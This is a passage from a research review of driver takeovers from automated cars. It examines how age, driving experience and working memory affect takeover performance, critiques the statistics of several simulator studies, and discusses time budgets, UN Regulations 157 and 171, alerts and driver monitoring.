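The two experiments also had different results for shifting. Schnebelen and colleagues tested it by having people connect numbers and letters alternately (1, A, 2, B and so on), and their scores did not help predict success. They point out that their reading task ended two seconds before the takeover request, which gave drivers time to switch. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the listening task went on until the request, so being able to switch quickly may have been more useful.

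### Older drivers with higher and lower capacity

Yan, Wang and He studied takeovers at Level 2 in *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*. Twelve drivers aged 21 to 28 and twelve aged 56 to 67 used a simulated car that steered and kept its speed at 90 km/h on a motorway. They did a 1-back task, in which they listened to numbers and repeated each one aloud after hearing the next. Four times they met a situation that called for a takeover and had to decide when to act without a takeover request.

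The researchers used a clustering program to group drivers by age as well as by accuracy and response time on the operation span task. The younger drivers formed one group, and the older drivers split into a higher-capacity and a lower-capacity group. Judging by the average ages, the two older groups had eight and four members, respectively.

| | Younger | Older, higher capacity | Older, lower capacity |
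|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on operation span | 92% | 70% | 41% |
| Time from switching automation on to taking over | 158 s | 143 s | 80 s |
| Average speed after taking over | 65 km/h | 56 km/h | 43 km/h |
| Minimum time-to-collision after taking over | 8.3 s | 16.9 s | 38.1 s |
| Variation in speed during the 1-back task | 0.04 m/s | 0.27 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Variation in lane position during the 1-back task | 3.5 cm | 4.6 cm | 10.4 cm |

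Yan and colleagues conclude that older drivers with higher working memory capacity took over about as well as younger drivers, and that those with lower capacity did worse than both groups. The second conclusion needs qualifying because the lower-capacity group, although they varied more in speed and lane position and made more steering corrections, also took over earlier, drove more slowly and kept a much longer time-to-collision. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to intervene without being asked, so taking over early is at least partly a good sign. The researchers describe it as compensation.

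Lower-capacity drivers may have appeared less steady because they took over sooner. Steadiness was measured during the 1-back task, when the automation could still be driving. Younger drivers averaged 25.25 metres per second in this period, almost exactly the automation's set speed of 25, and varied by only 0.04, so the car was probably driving itself for most of that time. Lower-capacity drivers may have spent more of the period steering for themselves, and manual driving varies more than automated driving. A fair comparison would use only manual driving, from the same point after each takeover.

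Working memory also doesn't easily explain why the older drivers with higher capacity drove about as steadily as the younger drivers. They scored higher than the other older drivers but still 22 percentage points below the younger group. If working memory determines how steadily people drive, they should have driven less steadily than the younger group. Perhaps capacity only matters below a certain level, or perhaps a few people in the lower-capacity group drove unusually for some other reason.

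In a group of four, one unusual driver is a quarter of the group. A smaller problem is that the groups were formed by age as well as memory, although the two older groups differed by only about two years on average. The reported statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. Many of the tests have 1,126 degrees of freedom, which roughly count the independent observations, but a comparison of three groups totalling 24 people has only 21. Measuring the same driver repeatedly gives more information about that driver, not about older people in general. The study is a reason to test more people, but it is weak support for the researchers' view that older drivers still need cognitive tests for their licences.

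### Capacity and load

All three experiments compare people with different working memory capacities, whereas many others study working memory load. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the n-back task both to measure capacity before a drive and to keep drivers' memory busy during one.

Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues studied mental workload at Level 2 in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*. Thirty-seven people aged 22 to 65 used hands-off automation in a simulator, once while watching the road and once while also doing a spoken 2-back task. In the critical takeovers, the car ahead began to brake as the takeover request sounded, and drivers had a time budget of three or five seconds.

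The memory task had no consistent effect on how soon drivers braked or put their hands on the wheel, how hard they slowed down, or how well they kept their lane. However, it narrowed their gaze. The standard deviation of horizontal gaze fell from 10.0 to 5.4 degrees during automation, and drivers looked less at the mirrors.

Drivers under load probably knew less about the traffic around them, yet braked as well as before. Goodridge and colleagues explain that a car growing rapidly larger in the windscreen triggers a well-practised response that needs little conscious thought. They expect load to impair lane changes in dense traffic more, because these require a decision. They cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which each increase in load added 300 milliseconds to the time between starting to steer and crossing into the next lane.

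The experiment cannot show whether load causes crashes, because the researchers excluded takeovers that ended in a collision from the analysis. Other studies have produced different results on load. *Effect of cognitive load on drivers' State and task performance* found that drivers controlled their lane position less well after non-optimal levels of load during automation. The n-back task in that experiment appeared on a screen, so looking away from the road may partly explain the poorer lane control.

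Mental load should affect people with less working memory capacity more, because the same task takes up a larger share of it. The review of young drivers mentions that, in manual driving, a memory task disturbed lane keeping less in drivers with high capacity. Peng and colleagues did not find this pattern, and in their experiment memory was significantly related to steering only when there was no listening task. But the listening task was to recognise a single letter, which hardly loads memory, so the experiment was a poor test of the idea.

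### Does awareness explain the benefit?

If working memory makes takeovers safer by improving awareness, drivers with more working memory capacity should be more aware, and among drivers with equal capacity, those who are more aware should take over more safely. Testing this requires measuring working memory, awareness and takeover performance in the same drivers. Peng's and Yan's teams did not measure awareness. Schnebelen and colleagues did, but left it out of their model because it depends on the situation rather than being a lasting characteristic of the driver. They suggest that working memory helped drivers build awareness in the five seconds available. Successful drivers had higher awareness scores, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

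Any effect of working memory capacity that works through awareness is also likely to be small. Suppose capacity correlates at 0.4 with awareness, and awareness correlates at 0.26 with takeover performance, the average Bakdash's team found across many tasks. If capacity affects performance only through awareness, its correlation with performance will be 0.4 × 0.26, or about 0.10. A study would need roughly 780 drivers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that weak.

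The correlation between Corsi score and success in the French experiment was about 0.21. If that is not a chance result, either awareness mattered more than usual in that scene, or spatial memory also helped in other ways. It may have helped drivers choose a manoeuvre, for example. At 110 km/h, the car was 244 metres from the obstacle when it issued the takeover request, and it needed about 67 metres to stop if the driver braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver could therefore wait almost six seconds, brake hard and stop in time without knowing about either of the fast cars. Most drivers who crashed had pulled out into the other lane. Some successful drivers may have known no more about the traffic than those who crashed, but chosen to brake, which required less knowledge of it.

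The Corsi score could also reflect a more general ability. Working memory capacity predicts reasoning and complex decision making, according to *Regulating Memory Use*, so people with high scores may be better at many things that help in a takeover.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing drivers the nearby cars on a display, so they would not need to remember them. If capacity helps mainly because drivers must remember these cars, the display should greatly reduce the advantage of high-capacity drivers. If the advantage stays the same, it must come mostly from something else, such as how they choose what to do.

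## Can the three factors be separated, and do they predict who will fail?

No experiment has yet clearly separated the effects of age, driving experience and working memory on takeovers. Older drivers usually have more experience and lower scores on memory tests, so a difference between age groups combines the effects of all three factors, which may work in opposite directions. Pooled analyses suggest that age affects takeover time much less than the time budget, the non-driving task or practice with takeovers. The most detailed attempt to predict crashes from drivers' lasting characteristics classified 71 percent of drivers correctly, but it missed two in five of those who crashed, and nobody has tested it on a new group of drivers.

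### How one factor can hide another

Suppose poorer working memory raises older drivers' chance of crashing after a takeover by ten percentage points, while longer experience lowers it by eight. A researcher who compares them with younger drivers would find a difference of only two points and might conclude that age hardly matters. But an older person who has driven very little would face the full ten-point increase.

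Researchers usually try to separate the effects of age and experience by putting both into one statistical model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The estimates are imprecise when the two are strongly correlated. Most people learn to drive at a similar age, so years licensed closely tracks age. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance of each estimate is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or 5.3 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated, so researchers need about five times as many drivers for the same precision.

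Annual driving distance is less closely tied to age, but it reflects only recent practice. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the younger and older groups did not differ significantly in how far or how often they drove. But the mean age was 27.8 in the younger group and 72.8 in the older group, so the older drivers had presumably been driving for decades longer.

Working memory needs different treatment because its decline may be one way ageing affects driving. If an age difference disappears after adjustment for working memory, age may still matter because it weakens memory. The unadjusted difference better predicts how 75-year-olds as a group will cope. Adjusting for memory helps to show why they differ from younger people, and whether a 75-year-old with a good working memory should expect the same difficulty.

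### How much of the memory result is really age?

Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between poorer memory updating and less steady steering across both age groups combined. The older group had poorer memory scores and steered less steadily, so the two measures would correlate across the whole sample even if memory made no difference within either group.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how strong this effect could be, although the paper does not include one. Older drivers got 75.0 percent right on the 2-back test and younger drivers 89.7 percent. The paper labels the spreads of 1.9 and 1.3 points as standard deviations, but they must be standard errors, because only then does the difference produce the reported t value of about 6.4. With 35 people in each group, the standard deviations are then 11.2 and 7.7 points, and the groups differ by 1.53 standard deviations.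 For two groups of equal size, that converts to a correlation between age group and accuracy of

1.53 ÷ √(1.53² + 4) ≈ 0.61.

The same method gives a correlation of 0.31 between age group and steering variability, which averaged 25.6 for older drivers and 19.8 for younger ones. If memory and steering variability were unrelated within each age group, their pooled correlation would be the product of their correlations with age group, 0.61 × 0.31, or about 0.19. That is nearly three-quarters of the reported 0.26.

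This probably overstates the problem, because the reported correlation is with the updating component, not with 2-back accuracy itself. People who scored high on that component were less accurate but also faster. Older people were slower, which weakens the component's link with age. Combining the component's published weights with the age difference on each measure gives a correlation with age of only about 0.30. Age would then contribute 0.30 × 0.31, or about 0.09, to the reported correlation, and adjusting for age would leave a correlation of about 0.18.

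With 70 drivers, a correlation of 0.18 is not statistically significant. Memory and steering may well be linked, but the link cannot be distinguished from an effect of age in this experiment. Both estimates are also approximate, because the steering averages appear to include takeovers with and without the listening task, while the 0.26 comes only from those without it. Peng and colleagues could check by calculating the correlation within each age group, though with 35 people in each, it would have to reach about 0.33 to be significant.

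### Age beside time, tasks and practice

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. One analysis compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a handheld device, which keeps most other things constant. The table shows the average differences. The figure for age comes from lecture slides by Martens and Zhang (2020), *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

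| Comparison within an experiment | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of shorter | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Older drivers instead of younger | +0.10 s |

Drivers with more time tend to use it, for example to check the mirrors, so the first row does not mean that a longer time budget is harmful.

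The age figure comes from only six studies, and one of those compared groups with average ages of 18 and 37, so it is little help in understanding old age. Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical test that, with six studies, can reach significance only if all six differences are in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). Their conclusion that age had no consistent effect is therefore compatible with a real effect in some situations. One would expect an average near zero if older drivers are slower after an absorbing task and as quick as younger drivers after watching the road.

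Zhang and colleagues did find longer takeover times in studies with older participants when they compared across studies (r = 0.22). They suspect this is partly because older people take part in different kinds of experiment. Universities often test students in simple simulators, while companies with advanced simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers.

Their own figures suggest that urgency is a better explanation than the type of simulator, which had almost no correlation with takeover time. Studies with older participants used less urgent situations (a rank correlation of −0.27), and drivers took longer to take over when the situation was less urgent (−0.42). Multiplying these two correlations gives 0.11, nearly half the rank correlation of 0.24 between age and takeover time. Age was not selected for the final model, which considered the influences together and allowed for differences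 between studies.

These analyses use the average for each group of drivers, so they cannot show which individuals are slow. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) has the same limitation. It applied machine learning to the data from Zhang's team, with age among 18 possible predictors. Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) modelled 753 separate takeovers in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*. According to Zhang and colleagues, time budget, traffic density and repetition significantly predicted takeover time in that study, while age had only a minor effect. But all the takeovers involved two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the result may not apply to other situations.

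Other pooled analyses focus more on non-driving tasks than on drivers. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments. They found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially when the tasks drew on the same abilities as driving. They also found weak evidence that shorter time budgets made takeovers worse. Age was not one of the influences they set out to compare.

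Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, estimated how different tasks affect takeover time at Level 3. Doing an active task instead of monitoring lengthened takeover time by 0.66 standard deviations, and having to put something away lengthened it by 0.63. A visual task lengthened it by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one.

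Evidence on drivers themselves is scarce partly because many researchers recruit whoever is available. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) noted this in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, their review of 36 simulator studies, most of which were designed to compare driving scenarios. Zhang and colleagues did not include driving experience or working memory capacity among their 18 variables. They recommend that future research on age also measure years of driving, reaction time and perceptual speed.

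Pooled analyses conflict even on factors studied far more often than age. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. Given these conflicts, an age difference of a tenth of a second in either direction warrants little confidence.

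Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and listed 23 influences on takeover time. They consider these influences so closely connected that it is difficult to isolate any one of them or compare its effect across studies. The figures they reproduce from an experiment by Körber and colleagues show that traffic can affect takeover time more than age does. Going from light to medium traffic added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds in both age groups. Older drivers were faster than younger ones in five of the six conditions, by no more than 0.45 seconds. In the published version, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) say that the influence of age, gender and driver traits on how much spare time drivers need is underexplored.

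Average takeover times are also a poor guide to who will fail. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so researchers leave that driver out of the average. If nine drivers each take three seconds and a tenth driver never responds, the average is still three seconds. A group with more drivers who never respond could therefore have the same average as another group but many more crashes.

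### Who would the best model have caught?

*Highly automated driving*, the French experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, recorded whether each driver crashed, so it comes closer to answering the question. Its five-predictor model classified the 113 drivers as follows.

| | Model predicted success | Model predicted a crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoided a collision | 50 | 13 | 63 |
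| Driver crashed | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The model correctly classified 80 of the 113 drivers (70.8 percent). Predicting that no driver would crash would have been correct for 63 (55.8 percent), so the tests added 17 correct classifications. The model still missed 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed and wrongly predicted crashes for 13 of the 63 who did not.

Seventy percent of the drivers the model flagged crashed, but that figure depends on how common crashes were. Schnebelen and colleagues deliberately adapted a scenario that had divided drivers fairly evenly in an earlier experiment, where 59 percent collided with another vehicle. Such a scenario gives researchers plenty of failures to study, but most real takeovers should be easier. The next table shows what the model's results would be in a group of 1,000 drivers where failure was rarer, if it recognised safe and unsafe drivers as accurately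 as before.

| Drivers who would fail | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged drivers who would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (as in the experiment) | 265 | 177 | 115 | 70% |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 196 | 13% |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 204 | 3% |

If 5 percent of drivers would fail, about seven of every eight drivers flagged by the test would be safe. If 1 percent would fail, 34 of every 35 flagged would be safe.

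Crashes are hard to predict partly because each person took over only once. A driver who crashed might have avoided the collision on another day by glancing at the mirror half a second earlier. The more the outcome depends on such luck, the less any test of lasting abilities can predict it. If every driver had the same 44 percent chance of crashing, about 50 of the 113 would still crash, and they would differ from the other drivers only by coincidence.

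Measurements from around the time of the takeover may be more informative. Schnebelen and colleagues cite one model that used pupil data to predict whether takeovers were safe, with 82 percent accuracy, and another that reached 84 percent with visual and physiological data. The three accuracies are not directly comparable because the drivers, hazards and definitions of a bad takeover differed.

### Why the 71 percent is probably too high

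Schnebelen and colleagues compared their 32,767 candidate models using leave-one-out validation. They fitted each model to 112 drivers, used it to predict the remaining driver's result, and repeated this until every driver had been left out once. This kept each driver's own result from influencing the weights used to predict it.

The researchers chose the combination of measures that gave the fewest wrong predictions for these 113 people, so each driver's result still influenced the choice of model.

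A large search can find a model that seems accurate even if none of the measures has any predictive value. If 32,767 people each guessed the outcomes for 113 drivers by tossing a coin, most would get about half right, but the best of them would typically get about 78 right, or 69 percent. The search had fewer chances of a lucky result than that many independent guessers would, because many of the candidate models differ by only one or two measures. Still, some of the model's advantage probably comes from the search.

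Before the search, the model with all 15 measures was right about 60 percent of the time. It made 45 errors, only five fewer than predicting success for every driver. The search reduced the errors to 33, raising accuracy to 71 percent. Some of that gain may be real, because dropping useless measures can improve a model, but accuracy on new drivers could easily be closer to 60 percent than to 71.

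When the researchers checked their result against shuffled data, in which the scores contained no information about who would crash, the predictions typically had about ten more errors than with the real data. That is about 43 errors, or about 62 percent correct. Predictions from the real scores were only about nine percentage points more accurate.

Even that comparison favours the model, because its five measures were chosen by searching thousands of combinations, while each shuffled set was tried only once. A fair test would shuffle which drivers crashed, repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record the best model. Doing this many times would show how often a search through meaningless data finds a model with 33 errors or fewer. The researchers could also repeat the search each time they left a driver out, so that the driver being predicted had no part in choosing the measures.

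The same caution applies to the selection of spatial memory and annual distance over age and years licensed in the model. This is some evidence that a driver's abilities and recent practice are more useful for prediction than age. But age and years licensed carry much the same information, and a small change in the sample can alter which of two such measures a search keeps. The experiment also included nobody over 60, so it could not detect any effect of age that begins later.

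### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers would first have to recruit people in whom the three factors are not strongly correlated. They would need older people who learned to drive late or have driven little, and young people who have driven a lot, such as delivery drivers. Each age group should also include people with high and low working memory capacity. If this reduced the correlation between age and experience from 0.9 to 0.3, the study would need only about a fifth as many drivers to estimate the two effects with the same precision.

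People who start driving late or drive little are unusual in other ways. Someone who got a licence at 50 may have lived in a city with good public transport or been nervous about driving. Researchers should therefore record these reasons, as well as each person's lifetime distance, recent distance and experience with automation. They should also test reaction speed separately and use several tests of working memory, because a single one may reflect a skill peculiar to that test. Zhang and colleagues also recommend including people over 80, whom most experiments leave out.

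Researchers should give every driver the same non-driving task and the same hazards, some after automation and some in manual driving, to find which differences between drivers are specific to takeovers. They should analyze the first takeover separately and include several more with different hazards to see whether the same people keep failing. They should count a driver who does not respond as a failure.

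Researchers cannot randomly assign age or driving experience, but they can randomly vary the demands on memory by adding an extra task or a display of nearby cars. If these changes affect people with low working memory capacity most, whatever their age, that would be better evidence of a cause than any correlation between test scores and crashes. To separate ageing from differences between generations, researchers would also have to retest the same people years later.

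The study would need about 194 drivers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between memory and takeover quality, and more if memory still overlaps with age and experience. Testing a prediction would take a larger sample. The French model identified 60 percent of crashes, but with only 50 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. Estimating it to within seven points either way would take about 190 drivers who crash, which means testing some 430 drivers in a scenario as hard as the French one. The researchers should use drivers whose data played no part in building the model, and finalize the model before testing any of them.

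## What do the differences mean for warning times, alerts, driver monitoring and licensing?

A small difference in average takeover time can mean a large difference in how many drivers run out of time, so time budgets should suit slow drivers rather than average ones. The UN's Level 3 rules partly deal with this by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond. Alerts that direct drivers' attention look promising, but researchers have tested many of them only on young adults. Monitoring systems are better at detecting closed eyes or a turned head than a lack of awareness. Cognitive tests do not yet predict failure well enough to decide who may drive these cars.

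### A time budget for slow drivers

Suppose drivers need a median of three seconds after a takeover request before they can act safely. The figures in this example are invented. Most drivers need about that long, but a few need much longer. A log-normal distribution has this shape, and with a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of drivers need between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds. The share who need more than seven seconds is

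1 − Φ(ln(7 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.69) ≈ 4.5%,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

In a second group with the same log standard deviation but a median of 3.5 seconds, about 8 percent of drivers need more than seven seconds. That is nearly twice the share in the first group, although the medians differ by only half a second.

| Time budget | Too slow, median 3 s | Too slow, median 3.5 s |
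|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s (the first group's average) | 40% | 52% |
| 5 s | 15% | 24% |
| 7 s | 4.5% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 1.8% |

A group can also have more slow drivers without having a higher median. If the first group's log standard deviation were 0.6 instead of 0.5, about 8 percent would again need more than seven seconds. This matters for older drivers, whose takeover times varied more than younger drivers' in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Researchers who want to help set a time budget should therefore report both the average and how long the slowest 5 or 1 percent took.

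Longer time budgets require the car to detect the problem sooner. With a budget of about 16 seconds, only one driver in 1,000 in the second group would run out of time. At 130 km/h, the car would then have to request a takeover almost 600 metres before the hazard. It can do that for a motorway exit, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

The example also leaves out drivers who never respond, for instance because they are asleep. No time budget is long enough for them, so the car needs a way to handle the situation without the driver.

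### What the Level 3 rules require

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request. The version that took effect in January 2023 sets out these stages:

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
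|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stop any entertainment on its own screens and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Make the alert stronger and include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin its own stop if the driver has not taken over |

When the car stops itself, which is called a minimum risk manoeuvre, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about nine seconds and 163 metres. If the driver does nothing and the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds after the takeover request, it could travel for about 19 seconds and 524 metres before stopping. If a severe fault occurs, the car may begin to stop immediately.

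Regulation 157 requires the car to strengthen its alert within four seconds of asking the driver to take over. The driver still has at least six seconds after those four seconds before the car begins its own stop, unless there is a severe fault. *Learning From Drivers*, a conference paper by Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), wrongly gives four seconds as the regulation's minimum transition time and proposes it as a "conservative" default time budget. In the invented example, 28 percent of the first group would need longer than that.

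The driver may also get less than ten seconds to take over. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue its request early enough to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is. The car must also be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle in its lane, whereas in many simulator experiments the car would have hit the obstacle if the driver had done nothing. Crash rates from those experiments therefore probably overstate the danger of a slow response in an approved car that is working properly.

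A hasty response may be more dangerous than a slow one. The system switches off when a driver holding the wheel steers firmly enough, so the driver can be in control only two seconds after the request. In the French experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, most of the drivers who crashed had pulled out in front of a faster car. A longer time budget would help those drivers only if they used it to check for traffic.

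Regulation 157 offers some protection here. If a driver responds to a takeover request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. Any one of these is enough, so a driver can count as attentive without having checked a mirror.

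### What the Level 2 rules require

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the rules limit how long the car may let them look away. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the latest time for each warning when a driver looks away while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. The table lists these times from the original version of the regulation, with the distance the car would travel in each at 110 km/h.

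| Time looking away | Latest point for | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | A request to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | An instruction to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 s | The start of an automatic stop | 550 m |

Drivers also get a warning after taking their hands off the wheel for five seconds, or up to ten if the car can confirm that they are watching the road.

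None of these times is a time budget for responding to a hazard. A driver could look away for four seconds and come upon a stopped car without getting any warning about where they were looking. If the system detects that it is approaching one of its limits, it must notify the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not define in seconds. The manufacturer must also document any limits the system cannot detect and justify why failing to detect them does not make the system unsafe. At a limit the system cannot detect, the driver's awareness is the main safeguard.

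A driver can cancel the warning about looking away by glancing at the road. The glance must be long enough for the situation, but the minimum is only 0.2 seconds, the length of the San Antonio driver's final glance. According to laboratory figures the NTSB cites, that is too short for drivers, especially older ones, to detect a sudden hazard reliably. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, for example by requiring a longer look back, but leaves the details to them.

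Later amendments allow the car to do more. A first set let manufacturers omit some requests to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A second set, adopted in June 2026, allows hands-off driving on motorways, where the car may begin manoeuvres without asking the driver. The car may also do this on other roads if the driver's hands are on the wheel, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads.

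GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes minutes of the discussion beforehand. Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but warned that the changes could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems.

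This is a weak answer to China's question, because the evidence that drivers become less vigilant at Level 2 applies to the earlier versions too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026 but kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so the public cannot check the evidence behind that approval. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an EU meeting expected to consider approval across the bloc has been postponed to 15 December.

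The UN is also preparing broader rules for cars that drive themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists a new regulation on automated driving systems among the texts adopted that month. Countries have six months to object before its adoption is final, according to a United Nations notice (2026), so it cannot take effect before 2027.

### Alerts that direct drivers' attention

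An alert can save time by showing drivers where to look. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which 12 people took over from a Level 3 car. In some takeovers, a red box appeared around the side mirror for four seconds when another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot. The box either flashed five times a second or stayed steady. In other takeovers, there was no box.

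Drivers were less likely to collide with this second hazard when the box flashed. The result is encouraging because a driver who has only looked ahead will miss a vehicle in the blind spot. But the 12 participants' average age was 26, so the experiment provides no evidence about older drivers, and in such a small group, one or two people could account for much of the difference in collisions.

Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested spoken warnings at Level 2 on a wider range of people. Their 48 participants were aged 24 to 69, and those who reported their experience had been licensed for 2 to 50 years. A simulated car drove itself at 60 mph for four seconds, and then the screens went blank for at least four seconds. When the view returned, a truck was blocking the way. Participants heard "left", "right" or "look"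 through headphones just before or as the view returned. On one drive, "left" and "right" named the side with a free lane, and on the other they named the side with the hazard.

People started steering sooner after "left" or "right" than after "look", were more likely to steer the correct way at first, and swerved less sharply. Takeovers were better and workload was lower when the word named the free lane. Participants also steered sooner when the word came earlier before the picture, up to 0.6 seconds ahead. These are averages for the whole group, so they do not show whether older or less experienced drivers benefited more.

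Each person did 48 of these takeovers, far more practice than any car owner will get. They also knew on each drive whether "left" meant the free lane or the hazard. A driver who hears the word for the first time in a year might steer toward the hazard.

A driver who hears "left" can steer correctly without being aware of the traffic. Martinez and Huang found that awareness was highest in both age groups when signals showed where other vehicles were rather than which way to go. An instruction may be best when the driver has no time to look, provided the car has correctly identified which lane is free. At Level 2, the car may not have detected the hazard, in which case it cannot give either kind of alert.

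### Warning drivers twice

Another way to gain time is to warn drivers before asking them to take over. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) had 32 people play Tetris on a phone in a simulated Level 3 car. They heard "attention please", then "take over please" three, five, seven or nine seconds later, when the car was seven seconds from the hazard.

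A gap of five seconds worked best overall. With that gap, drivers put their hands on the wheel quickly and rated their awareness as sufficient. Drivers took over sooner with gaps of five or seven seconds than with gaps of three or nine. If the first warning comes too early, drivers may go back to what they were doing.

The participants were 19 to 26 years old and had driven an average of only 206 km in the past year, so most would count as novices in other studies. The experiment suggests that inexperienced drivers can use an early warning, but it had no experienced group, so it can't show whether inexperienced drivers need the warning more. It also didn't test a single warning, though the researchers cite other experiments in which drivers did better with two warnings than with one.

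They also divided the participants by neuroticism, a tendency to experience negative emotions such as worry. The more neurotic half tended to take over immediately, before they were fully aware of the situation, and longer gaps helped them become more aware. The other half did not strictly need a particular gap. If these findings hold, a slightly longer gap could be the standard for everyone, without any need to assess drivers' personalities.

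With five seconds between the messages, the first warning comes 12 seconds before the hazard, or 333 metres away at 100 km/h. That much notice is practical for roadworks marked on a map, but often not for a sudden obstacle. The simulated road had no other traffic, so the experiment could not show whether drivers used the extra seconds to check for cars behind them.

An early warning is also useless if the driver does not notice it. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested peppermint scent as an extra cue. When the experimenter received the release signal three seconds before the audible takeover request, participants reported smelling the scent in only two of eight takeovers. The researchers had just 33 usable takeovers from 18 people and draw no conclusion about the best timing.

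### What cameras and wearables detect

Cameras can record eye closure, blinking, facial expressions, head movements and gaze direction. Sensors on the body can record heart rate, sweating, breathing and the electrical activity of the brain or muscles. Steering and lane position can also show signs of tiredness, but they are poor indicators when the automation is steering.

Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026), in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, reviewed 85 studies of such methods, mostly published between 2021 and 2025. Only 12 directly concerned Level 3. Another 20 tested vigilance under laboratory conditions, 49 used driving tasks that approximated the demands of automation, and four were reviews. Methods that work well in manual driving may not work as well at Level 3, because the driver may be legitimately watching a film.

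The studies also reported their results in different ways. Accuracy alone can be misleading because dangerous states are uncommon. If a driver is drowsy for 20 of 1,000 minutes, a monitor that always classified the driver as alert would be 98 percent accurate but would miss every drowsy minute. A much better monitor, correct in 95 percent of drowsy minutes and 95 percent of alert ones, would detect 19 of the 20 drowsy minutes, but it would also give false alarms in 49 of the 980 alert minutes, and drivers might soon learn to ignore it.

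Body sensors may give some warning of a poor takeover. In another experiment described by the AAA Foundation, 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car before taking over. Changes in skin conductance, which rises with sweating, were the most important predictors of their performance, followed by heart rate. Predictions were best when they used about 11 seconds of data from before the takeover.

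But sweating indicates arousal, which may come from the game as well as the road. The predictions also need testing on older people, whose skin and heart may respond differently. The Foundation sees great potential for improving predictions with models that learn from the individual driver. Such a model would need a record of that person's takeovers, but the owner of a reliable Level 3 car may have had very few.

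Mostafavi and colleagues cite a program called DeepTake that predicted takeover time with 93 percent accuracy and takeover quality with 83 percent accuracy. They also cite research showing that such programs often do worse with unfamiliar drivers or situations. A program trained mainly on students could therefore be least reliable for older drivers, who most need its help.

### Why eyes on the road do not prove awareness

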